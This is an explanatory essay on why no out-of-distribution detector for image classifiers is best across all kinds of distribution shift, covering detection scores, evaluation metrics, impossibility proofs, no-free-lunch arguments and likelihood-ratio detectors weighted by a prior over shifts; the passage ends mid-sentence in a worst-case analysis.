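# Why no single out-of-distribution detector is best for every kind of shift

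## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what kinds of shift it meets

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs to a trained model that come from a different distribution than the model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier assigns every picture a label from a fixed list, so even a picture of something not on the list gets a label, often with high confidence. A detector is meant to catch such pictures before anyone relies on the label, for example so that a person can look at them instead. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed standard tests for the task and, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined its name.

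Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into the thousand categories of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and receives three pictures. The first shows an animal outside those categories, so every available label is wrong. The second shows an animal from the list, but the photograph is badly blurred. The third is a sharp photograph of that same animal, but an attacker has slightly changed the pixels to produce a wrong label (an adversarial change). The classifier's label is untrustworthy in all three cases.

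Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, tested close equivalents of all three on a vision transformer, a common type of image network. The network's accuracy was 85% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 42% under strong blur, and below 1% under an attack computed against the network itself. One very simple detector they tried flags a picture when the classifier's confidence in its top label is low. They compared its scores for random pairs of one OOD picture and one ordinary picture, where guessing would pick out the OOD picture 50% of the time. The OOD picture had the more suspicious score in 96% of pairs for nature photographs of new classes, 89% for blur, and 27% for the attack.

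A result of 27% is worse than guessing. Confidence measures how much better a picture matches one label than the others. An unfamiliar animal tends to match several labels a little, and blur removes the details that distinguish the labels, so both usually lower confidence. The attack lowers the probability of the correct label as far as it can. This usually brings a wrong label close to certainty, so the altered picture ends up with higher confidence than an untouched one. The attack can still be detected with a score that measures distances inside the network (the Mahalanobis distance, described below). That score reached 78% on the attacked pictures and 99.7% on the blurred ones, but only 90% on the new classes.

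### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, write P for the distribution of the training data and Q for a different distribution. An input drawn from P is in-distribution (ID), an input drawn from Q is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the change from P to a particular Q is a shift. These terms describe where an input came from, which its appearance may not reveal. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, point out that "lakeside" is an ImageNet-1K category and "basin" is not, although many photographs of the two look the same. No detector can tell such photographs apart.

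A detector consists of a score s(x), computed from one input x, and a threshold τ. It flags x when s(x) > τ. (Many papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means ID.) The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Lowering τ can raise either rate but cannot reduce it. The designer can fix the false-alarm rate in advance, because it depends only on P and the designer has samples from P. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual practice of choosing the threshold so that the detector accepts about 95% of ID data. The detection rate also depends on Q, and the designer usually has no samples from Q at that stage.

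To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain the area more simply as the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. The percentages for the three pictures above are AUROCs.

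For example, if four ID inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three OOD inputs have scores of 4, 6 and 7, there are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The OOD score of 4 exceeds three of the ID scores, while 6 and 7 each exceed all four, so the OOD input has the higher score in 11 pairs and the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. A threshold of 5.5 gives no false alarms and catches two of the three OOD inputs. A threshold of 3.5 catches all three but also flags one of the four ID inputs. If the detector and the ID inputs stay the same but the three OOD inputs come from a different shift and have scores of 0, 1.5 and 4, the OOD score is higher in only 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 pairs, and the AUROC falls to 33%. The AUROC therefore depends on the detector, P and Q together, and is undefined without Q.

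The other common measure is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The name, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is confusing because the "positive" inputs are the ID ones. FPR95 equals one minus the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In one test, Liang and colleagues cut it from 34.7% to 4.3%, so the detection rate rose from 65.3% to 95.7%. They had tuned their method on 1,000 held-out images from the same OOD collection, which a designer with no samples from Q could not do.

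The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders even when the shift is the same. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compared their energy score with plain confidence on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs. Confidence had a slightly higher AUROC, 91.9% against 91.0%, but energy had a lower FPR95, 36% against 48%.

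Neither measure depends on the OOD share, the fraction of test inputs that are OOD. If that share is 1%, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 95 inputs correctly and 495 falsely out of 10,000. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on the share. Precision here is the fraction of flags that are correct when OOD is the positive class.

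### Kinds of shift

A kind of shift is a family of shifts with a common cause, and the literature mostly distinguishes two kinds. In semantic shift, inputs come from classes that were absent from training, so the training and test labels do not overlap. In covariate shift, inputs look different but still belong to the training classes, as when a classifier of handwritten characters receives typed ones, or a classifier of photographs receives cartoons. The distribution of images, P(x), changes, while the relation between image and label, P(y|x), stays the same.

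Semantic shifts can be near-OOD, where inputs closely resemble the training data, or far-OOD, where they plainly differ from it. For a classifier of cats, trucks and airplanes, a dog is near-OOD and a house number is far-OOD. There is no agreed boundary between the two. The line between semantic and covariate shift is not always sharp either. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". A cat is a new class and so a semantic shift, but if training in effect taught the classifier to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is just an unusual-looking animal and so a covariate shift.

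Researchers also disagree about which shifts a detector should flag. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes semantic shift as the mainstream target and the detection of covariate shift as controversial, since a good classifier should still give the right label when the style changes. It makes an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be wiser to reject anything unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines OOD more narrowly, counting only inputs from outside the training categories. Other researchers call an input OOD whenever the model misclassifies it, whatever its origin. Vision-language models such as CLIP match pictures with text and let the user supply the list of classes after training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision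 Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with these models, the definition of the task and its benchmarks have shifted significantly.

The widest sense, any Q that differs from P, covers all of these cases. Guille-Escuret and colleagues took it as their starting point and assembled test images of five kinds, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data:

- new classes, from three existing collections;
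- corruptions, namely defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and altered brightness, each at the strongest of five levels;
- adversarial changes from two attack algorithms, each computed either against the network under test (a white-box attack) or against a different network (a black-box attack);
- synthetic images, which image generators produced for the ImageNet categories;
- images with several labels, in which objects from at least two training classes fill much of the picture.

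In an image with several labels, every object is familiar but any single label is incomplete, so the image fits neither of the two usual categories of shift. The missing label can matter, since a system that looks for dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat". To check that detectors were responding to the extra label, Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested pictures from the same source that showed only one of the relevant classes. Most detectors performed close to chance on those pictures.

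The five kinds are not a complete list. *TASTE* (2026), for instance, also tests structured geometric changes. Its corruption tests cover 19 types at five levels of severity.

A detector's flag does not show which kind of shift caused it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents the scores of several detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers on OOD inputs including flipped photographs, adversarial changes, butterflies and handwritten digits. Each group's scores were separated from those of the ID data, so AUROCs were high. But the groups' scores overlapped heavily, and identifying an input's group from its score was much less accurate.

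### The scores that recur in the literature

Most detectors for images reuse an existing classifier, a neural network whose next-to-last layer represents an image as a long list of numbers called features. The network uses these features to compute one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The first five scores below use these quantities, and the sixth needs a separate model.

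- Maximum softmax probability (MSP), from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the most probable class, and a low value counts as suspicious.
- ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, is the same probability after two adjustments: it divides the logits by a constant, often a large one such as 1,000, and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability.
- Energy, from Liu and colleagues, is −log Σ exp(fᵢ), where the fᵢ are the logits (in its simplest form), and a high value counts as suspicious.
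- Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced as a score for neural networks, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, with an allowance for how widely the training features spread in each direction.
- The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues is the distance from an image's features to those of the k-th closest training image, where k is a number such as 50.
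- Likelihood under a generative model is the probability density that a model of the images themselves assigns to an input, an idea that Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace to a paper by Bishop from 1994, and a low value counts as suspicious.

Even closely related scores can differ on the same picture. MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Energy also depends on the logits' overall size. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number have almost identical MSPs, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

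*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores from logits measure uncertainty about which training label applies, and scores from features measure distance from the training features. Neither measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs.

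### What "best" could mean

One detector dominates another if it is at least as good on every shift considered and better on some, so dominance depends on which shifts are considered. In the vision-transformer tests of Guille-Escuret and colleagues, energy had AUROCs of 98.7% on the nature photographs, 94.5% on blur and 25.2% on the white-box attack. ODIN had 97.1%, 87.2% and 11.9%, so energy dominates ODIN on these three shifts. It no longer does if Gaussian noise is included, because ODIN reached 94.0% there and energy 91.2%. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report that almost all the existing detectors are Pareto-optimal across the whole benchmark, which means that no other detector dominates them.

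The claim that no detector is best can mean several things, which need different kinds of support. One is the observation that no existing detector dominates on today's benchmarks. In 2018, Lee and colleagues wrote that they knew of no universal detector for both OOD and adversarial inputs, and proposed the Mahalanobis distance as a remedy. *TASTE* later reported that no detector dominates consistently across benchmarks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 detectors on 56 models, reports that a method that looks stable on near-OOD data may be unreliable on other shifts, and vice versa. In *SABRE* (2026), the strongest detector on natural images is not the strongest on tissue images, where several detectors rate ordinary tissue as more anomalous than genuine outliers. A better scoring method could change this conclusion.

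A mathematical result shows that no detector, present or future, can be good against every possible shift. The result covers every conceivable distribution Q, including many that no camera or attacker will ever produce, so it does not by itself explain why a particular detector fails on blurred photographs. It also leaves open whether one detector could outperform all others on every shift in a short, realistic list.

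A user cannot choose a detector without making assumptions, even with only two detectors and two shifts. Someone picking between MSP and the Mahalanobis distance for the three pictures at the start has to decide how much unknown animals matter compared with blur and attacks. Any choice implies such a weighting, a prior over shifts, whether or not the user writes it down. If one detector were best on every shift in a list, the user would not need weights, but would still have to assume that the list is complete.

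## The proof that every detector fails against some shift

A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible inputs into a region A, which it flags, and the rest, which it accepts. To find a shift that it misses, let Q be P restricted to the accepted inputs. One could sample from this Q by drawing ordinary ID inputs and throwing away each one that the detector flags. Every remaining input lies outside A, so the detection rate is zero. The argument uses nothing about how the detector works. (If a detector never flags an ID input, any other mixture of ID inputs will do for Q.)

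This Q may be too close to P to matter. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Q is P with 5% of its probability removed. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is also 5%. Even a detector designed for this Q could not exceed an AUROC of 52.5%. The classifier's accuracy also falls only slightly, if at all. If it labels 85% of ID inputs correctly, removing 5% of the inputs can raise its error rate from 15% to at most 15/95, so it still labels at least 84.2% of the inputs from Q correctly.

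The same argument has a more serious consequence with a different choice of Q. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 15% of ID inputs and the detector flags 5% of them. Even if every flagged input is a mistake, unflagged mistakes make up 10% of P. If Q consists only of these unflagged mistakes, the classifier is wrong on every input, the detector flags nothing, and the total variation distance between P and Q is at least 85%.

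The general result is Theorem B.1 of *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which states that for any detector and any P, there is a Q on which the detector does no better than random guessing. The proof assumes that half the test inputs are OOD. The detector's probability of error is then ½(1 + P(A) − Q(A)), where P(A) is the false-alarm rate and Q(A) the detection rate. Guessing has an error of ½, so the detector is no better than guessing whenever Q(A) ≤ P(A), and such a Q always exists. For the Q in the first paragraph, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the error is ½(1 + 0.05 − 0) = 52.5%. The theorem allows Q to be arbitrarily close to P, or even equal to it, so it does not show by itself that a detector must miss anything important.

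### A shift that leaves every score unchanged

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a more informative result in Proposition 1 of *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They treat detection as a statistical test on a single input x. The null hypothesis is that x came from P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution in a family of candidates. The detector rejects the null hypothesis for certain values of its score s(x). The test uses only one input because a system must decide whether to trust each label as it arrives.

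The score reduces each input to one number. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so very different photographs can have the same score. Two distributions can therefore produce each score equally often, but from different inputs. Zhang and colleagues construct such a Q as follows.

1. Start with P and the distribution of scores that it produces.
2. Find scores that different inputs share. For each such score t, choose a set B of inputs that contains some but not all of the probability at that score, so that 0 < P(B | s = t) < 1.
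3. Multiply the probability of the inputs in B by a number λ between 0 and 1. Then divide all the probabilities at score t by λP(B | s = t) + 1 − P(B | s = t), which restores the total at that score.
4. Leave the inputs at all other scores as they were.

The inputs in B are rarer under Q than under P, so the distributions differ. But every score is equally common under both, so any rule based on the score flags the same share of inputs from Q as from P. The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is 50%.

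For example, suppose P produces four pictures, each 25% of the time. A detector gives the cat and the truck a score of 1, and the dog and the ship a score of 2. Applying λ = 1/3 to the truck lowers its probability to 12.5% and raises the cat's to 37.5%, but half the inputs still score 1 and half still score 2. Removing the truck and the ship altogether would also leave this split unchanged. A camera moved from a harbour to a living room might produce a shift like this. Each picture would still be an ordinary ID picture, and many users would not want the detector to flag it.

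The proposition's one condition, non-degeneracy, is that for some set of scores with positive probability, the score does not determine the input. A detector could violate it by numbering every possible digital image and using the number as the score. No two images would then share a score, so step 2 would be impossible. The condition is necessary for a shift that leaves the scores exactly unchanged, but a detector that violates it still fails on other shifts. For example, if Q is P restricted to the half of the inputs with the lowest scores, the AUROC is 25%.

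The proof also allows the score to depend on P in any way, including through the exact probability density, so more training data or a better model of P would not remove the problem. Better knowledge of P can even make a particular shift harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a trained image generator, Glow, as P itself, so that they knew the density exactly. With celebrity photographs as the OOD inputs, the exact density had an AUROC of 96%. They then trained a smaller model on 40,000 images generated by Glow and deliberately stopped early. Its density was less accurate but had an AUROC of 98%, because its errors happened to lower the density of the celebrity photographs more than that of the ID images. Having only samples from P adds a further difficulty, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a separate impossibility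 theorem for that case.

### Why different detectors fail on different shifts

Even if every detector fails against some shift, one detector could still be the best. All detectors could fail on the same shifts, and one could outperform the rest on all the others. Zhang and colleagues give an example that rules this out.

Let P be a distribution over points in the plane whose two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, are independent standard normal variables. Its log-density is −log 2π − (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A detector that flags low density therefore flags points far from the origin. Zhang and colleagues define two shifts:

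- To sample from Q, draw a point from P and reverse the sign of x₂ if the two coordinates have opposite signs. All points end up in the upper-right or lower-left quarter of the plane.
- To sample from R, draw a point from P and move it to a point (z, z) on the line x₁ = x₂ at the same distance from the origin, so that z² = (x₁² + x₂²)/2.

Neither shift changes any point's distance from the origin, so the log-density has the same distribution under P, Q and R. The log-density, and any other score computed from it alone, therefore has an AUROC of 50% on both shifts.

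Yet R is very easy to detect. A point from P has zero probability of lying exactly on the line x₁ = x₂, so a detector that flags only points on that line catches every point from R without false alarms. To allow for rounding, the detector can flag points whose coordinates differ by less than 0.01, which gives a false-alarm rate of only about 0.6%.

The second detector is nearly perfect on a shift where the log-density is at chance, but it fails on others. Suppose a shift adds 10 to both coordinates of every point from P. The difference x₁ − x₂ stays the same, so a score based on it has an AUROC of 50%. The log-density detects this shift almost perfectly, because the shifted points are typically about 14 units from the origin and P produces a point more than 5 units away only about four times in a million.

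The same trade-off exists between almost any two detectors. Suppose they have equal false-alarm rates but flag different ID inputs. Then the inputs that only the first detector flags and the inputs that only the second flags have equal, nonzero probability under P. If Q is P restricted to the inputs that only the first flags, the first detects 100% of Q and the second detects 0%. Restricting P to the inputs that only the second flags reverses the result, so neither detector is at least as good as the other for every Q.

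The exception is a pair of detectors that differ only on a set of inputs with zero probability under P. Flagging more of that set causes no false alarms, so it can only help. In the plane, the low-density detector can be improved by also flagging the line x₁ = x₂, then improved again by adding the line x₁ = 2x₂, and so on. This process has no final step, because the lines through the origin together cover the whole plane, and a detector that flagged them all would flag everything.

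### How the result differs from Wolpert's theorem

Seleznova and colleagues call their theorem "no free lunch", after a family of results about learning algorithms. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" problems on which the first has the lower expected error as problems on which the second does. Error here is measured only on inputs outside the training set. This holds even if one algorithm is cross-validation, which picks the method that predicts held-out data best, and the other is "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that predicts it worst.

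Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a person who tries to predict, on each of three mornings, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any rule for predicting from the previous days makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last one. If all eight histories have equal weight, every rule has an average error of ½.

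Wolpert's theorem thus concerns an average over all problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues' proposition identifies a bad shift for each detector without averaging. The proposition does not imply that all detectors are equally good overall, and averaging over shifts would not make them equal either. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the weighting of the Qs treats them all alike, a detector's average detection rate is the share of possible inputs that it flags. For a given false-alarm rate, the best detector on average is the one that flags the most inputs, which means flagging the least probable ones under P. This differs from the oatmeal example because a designer who knows P can tell which inputs will cause few false alarms if flagged, whereas in that example the past has no bearing on the future.

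The equal weighting is also the most disputed part of Wolpert's result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, according to which equal weights amount to assuming a random universe where learning is impossible, so all algorithms would be expected to do equally badly. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that the uniform distribution is a mathematical tool and not a belief about the world, and that anyone who rejects it still has to argue for a particular distribution that favours their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this misplaces the burden of proof, since Wolpert has not justified the uniform distribution either.

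Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that needs no weights: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. The Gaussian example has this form, with detectors in place of learning algorithms, so the objections to equal weighting do not affect it. They also discuss Belot's results on prediction, in which for every algorithm another is strictly better, so none is best, much like the detector that keeps gaining lines.

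Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the sceptical conclusion that all algorithms are equally unjustified. Many standard algorithms need both data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions. Bayesian learning, for instance, requires the user to supply a prior. One can often prove that such an algorithm does well relative to the model, but one cannot prove that the model suits every situation. They add that the assumptions can be specific to one application and need not describe the whole universe.

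No one can prove that a detector built from P alone works against every shift. But a method built from both P and a specified shift can be provably optimal for that shift, as Zhang and colleagues note about likelihood ratios. A designer might know, for example, that a camera's lens will gather dust, which is a much more modest assumption than a claim about all possible distributions.

### Whether a batch of inputs helps

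Proposition 1 concerns one input at a time, but a user can test many inputs from the same source together. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) treats both tasks as hypothesis tests and describes single-sample detection as poorly suited to detecting distribution shifts.

The shift Q in the Gaussian example is much easier to detect from a batch than from a single point. A point from P falls in the upper-right or lower-left quarter half the time, and a point from Q always does. With a single point and a false-alarm rate of 5%, no detector can catch more than 10% of the points from Q. With ten points, a test that flags the batch when all ten fall in those two quarters always catches Q and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,024.

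Extra inputs don't help, however, if the test uses only the score that the shift leaves unchanged. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that averages the negative log-likelihood over a batch and flags the batch if the average is too far from its value on the training data. In the Gaussian example, Q and R leave the distribution of this average unchanged for a batch of any size. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test may also miss a distribution whose typical samples all lie among the typical samples of the model, even with unlimited data.

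A batch test that uses the inputs in full can detect any one fixed shift if the batch is large enough. The difficulty returns when the batch has a given size and the shift could be of many kinds. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, studied tests of whether a sample came from a given distribution, with alternatives that depart from it in infinitely many perpendicular directions. Janssen shrank the departures in proportion to 1/√n for a sample of size n, so that a test designed for one particular alternative would have the same power at every sample size. For a false-alarm rate α and scaled departures of at most K, the theorem limits the total power of any test:

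Σ (largest difference between power and α in each direction)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

If α = 5% and K = 2, the right-hand side is about 2.55. A one-sided test designed for a single known direction has 64% power at that distance. Reaching 50% power in one direction exceeds α by 0.45 and uses up 0.45², or about 0.2, of the 2.55, so no test can reach 50% in more than 12 directions. A test that spread its power evenly over 100 directions could reach at most 21% in each, and over 10,000 directions at most 6.6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

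Janssen proved this for alternatives with a particular Gaussian structure, and the bound is the same for every batch size. A larger batch makes smaller departures detectable, but the test is still more sensitive in a few directions to departures that are only just detectable. *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests* (Barron, 1989) gives a corresponding limit for shifts that do not shrink as the batch grows. Barron divides the possible inputs into cells and measures a shift by how much the cells' probabilities change. Tests with uniformly small error rates against all sufficiently large shifts exist if the number of cells that matter under P is of the same order as the batch size, but not if it is of a larger order, so the division into cells must be coarse.

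Janssen advises finding out which directions a test is most sensitive to and using knowledge of the experiment to choose a test. The widely used Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the cumulative distribution of a sample with the expected one, is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to changes in the median. Adaptive tests let the data select the directions, but Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, reports that none is superior overall.

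Most detectors judge each picture separately, but a flag on a batch also doesn't identify which picture to send to a person. If 1% of the pictures are OOD, the distribution of the whole stream differs from P by at most 1% in total variation, even when each OOD picture is obviously odd.

### Whether the proof matters for natural shifts

One objection is that nobody designs natural shifts to defeat a detector. The Q in Proposition 1 depends on the detector's exact score, and fog or an unknown animal is very unlikely to leave the distribution of that score unchanged. The Q in the proof also contains only inputs that P can produce. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable, though untestable, to assume that many natural OOD images have zero probability under P. For example, one would not expect to draw a house number from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, even with infinitely many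 samples. If that is right, a detector that used the exact density of P would catch every house number.

Natural shifts do defeat detectors, although the theorem does not predict failure on any particular one. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles often assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to their training photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a generative model, on small pictures of clothing and used its likelihood to detect handwritten digits. The AUROC was 9.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

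Proposition 1 does not explain this result. A shift that leaves the scores unchanged gives an AUROC of 50%, but here the scores changed greatly in the wrong direction, so reversing the score would have caught most of the digits. The failure was avoidable for this type of model. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the same architecture to assign low likelihoods to digits, the AUROC rose to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of the clothing pictures fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. However, that training required knowing the shift, because it used examples of the digits.

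Optimism is also less justified when someone chooses the inputs, because an attacker who can compute the detector's score can search for harmful inputs with ordinary scores. The white-box attack on the vision transformer defeated plain confidence as a detector, although it wasn't designed to fool the detector.

Even without an attacker, the objection does not help anyone choose a detector. Wolpert similarly argues that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not establish which learning algorithm to use on them.

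## How a prior over shifts determines the best detector

If a user knows exactly which shift to expect, the best detector flags the inputs x with the largest likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under P and Q, or the probability densities if inputs are continuous. By a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, no other detector has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. Because this holds at every false-alarm rate, the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the task has the same form whether the OOD inputs come from a new class, a corruption or a different domain.

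El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, compare choosing which inputs to flag to investing a budget, where the budget is the allowed false-alarm rate. Flagging an input x uses p(x) of the budget and returns q(x) in detections, so the best detector flags the inputs with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x) until the budget is used up. Flagging inputs that P never produces uses none of the budget.

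The proof is short. Let F be the region where q(x) > c·p(x), with c chosen so that F has exactly the permitted false-alarm rate, and let G be any other region whose false-alarm rate is no higher. Inputs that lie in both regions contribute equally to both detection rates, so only the rest matter. The inputs in F alone have more than c times as much probability under Q as under P, and the inputs in G alone have at most c times as much. G alone also has no more probability under P than F alone, so it cannot have more under Q. (If no c gives exactly the right false-alarm rate, the detector flags inputs on the borderline with a suitable probability.)

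Suppose 90% of the pictures from P are ordinary, 5% are blurred and 5% show unusual objects. A camera fault then causes shift A, in which 80% of pictures are blurred and 20% are ordinary. Assume the pictures within each group look the same before and after the shift, so only the group helps distinguish A from P. The likelihood ratio of A to P is 0.8/0.05 = 16 for blurred pictures, 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for ordinary ones and 0 for unusual objects. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector for A flags every blurred picture and catches 80% of A.

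The share of inputs that are OOD does not affect this ranking. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the probability that an input is OOD rises with the likelihood ratio, whatever the share.

### Several shifts with different weights

Suppose the camera might instead move to a new place, causing shift B, in which 80% of pictures show unusual objects and 20% are ordinary. The best detector for B flags unusual objects, so it catches 80% of B but none of A, and the best detector for A catches none of B. A user who does not know which shift will occur has to weigh each detector's detection rate on A against its rate on B, and the simplest way is to take a weighted average.

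Let Q₁, …, Qₖ be the possible shifts and w₁, …, wₖ their weights, which add up to one. For a detector that flags the region F, the average detection rate is

w₁Q₁(F) + … + wₖQₖ(F) = M(F),

where M is the mixture of the shifts. To draw an input from M, one picks a shift at random according to the weights and then draws an input from it. The average detection rate over many shifts is therefore the detection rate against one distribution, M, and the lemma applies to it directly. The best detector flags inputs for which

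[w₁q₁(x) + … + wₖqₖ(x)] / p(x)

is large. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) includes a full proof for a finite list of alternatives. *Confidence intervals with maximal average power* (2019) uses the same argument for a continuous range of alternatives, with an integral in place of the sum.

In the example, let w be the weight on A and 1 − w the weight on B. The ratio for the mixture is 16w for blurred pictures, 16(1 − w) for unusual objects and 0.22 for ordinary pictures. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector flags blurred pictures if w is above ½ and unusual objects if w is below ½. The table shows the detection rates, with the average for w = 0.7 in the last column.

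| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection of A | Detection of B | Average at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag blurred pictures | 5% | 80% | 0% | 56% |
| Flag unusual objects | 5% | 0% | 80% | 24% |
| Toss a coin between the two rules | 5% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Flag both groups | 10% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A user who can accept a 10% false-alarm rate no longer has to choose between A and B. The weights still matter in extreme cases. If w is above about 98.6%, the ratio for unusual objects falls below 0.22, and it is better to use the second half of the allowed false alarms on ordinary pictures, which do occur in A.

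The weights can reflect importance as well as probability. If B is twice as likely as A but missing a picture from A is three times as bad, the weights favour A by 3 to 2, and a detector limited to 5% false alarms should flag blur.

The conflict also arises without the artificial groups. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (2026), a paper on financial trading, proves a similar result for Gaussian distributions. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution in the plane, and two shifts move its centre by the same distance in different directions. The best detector for each shift flags every point beyond a straight line perpendicular to the movement. The two lines differ, so no detector is best for both shifts. If the movements are two units long and at right angles, the best detector for one shift catches 64% of the points from that shift at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 5% of the points from the other.

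Some users may not want to maximise a plain average, because they may value raising a detection rate from 0% to 10% more than raising it from 70% to 80%. *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework* (2025) covers goals that are nonlinear functions of the detection rates. The best rule for such a goal is still a threshold on a weighted likelihood ratio, but the weights may differ from the user's original ones. For example, a user with w = 0.7 who maximises the average square root of the detection rate does best by flagging 84% of blurred pictures and 16% of unusual objects. This catches 68% of A and 12% of B.

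Flagging an input when its likelihood ratio is large for at least one of the shifts can be worse than guessing, as Lehmann (2006) shows in *On likelihood ratio tests*. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, one shift has the density 1.5√x, and the other has the mirror-image density 1.5√(1 − x). The larger of the two densities peaks at 1.5 at the ends of the interval, but the other is zero there, so their average is only 0.75, compared with 1.06 in the middle. At a 5% false-alarm rate, flagging the ends catches 4.1% of each shift and flagging the middle catches 5.3%. Lehmann lists two disadvantages of averaging, which are that someone has to choose the weights and that the resulting score is usually more complicated.

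The mixture formula applies to single inputs. Suppose a user receives two pictures and knows that any shift would be the same for both, either A or B. One picture is blurred and the other shows an unusual object. Each is suspicious by itself, but A never produces unusual objects and B never produces blur, so neither shift can produce the pair. For a batch, the user has to calculate the probability of the whole batch under each shift and then average.

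### Preparing for the worst case

A cautious user might try to avoid weights by maximising the lowest detection rate over all possible shifts. El-Yaniv and Nisenson analyse this as a game. The designer chooses the probability of flagging each input, subject to a limit on the false-alarm rate. An adversary who knows these probabilities then chooses Q.

If the adversary can choose any Q and the false-alarm rate is limited to 5%, the designer can guarantee a detection rate of only 5%. Under that limit, at least one input that P can produce must have a flagging probability of 5% or less, and the adversary can choose a Q that produces only that input. The designer gets the best guarantee by flagging 5% of inputs at random. (Inputs with zero probability under P can all be flagged without raising the false-alarm rate.) A detector that uses no randomness guarantees nothing, because it always accepts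 some input and the adversary can send that one.

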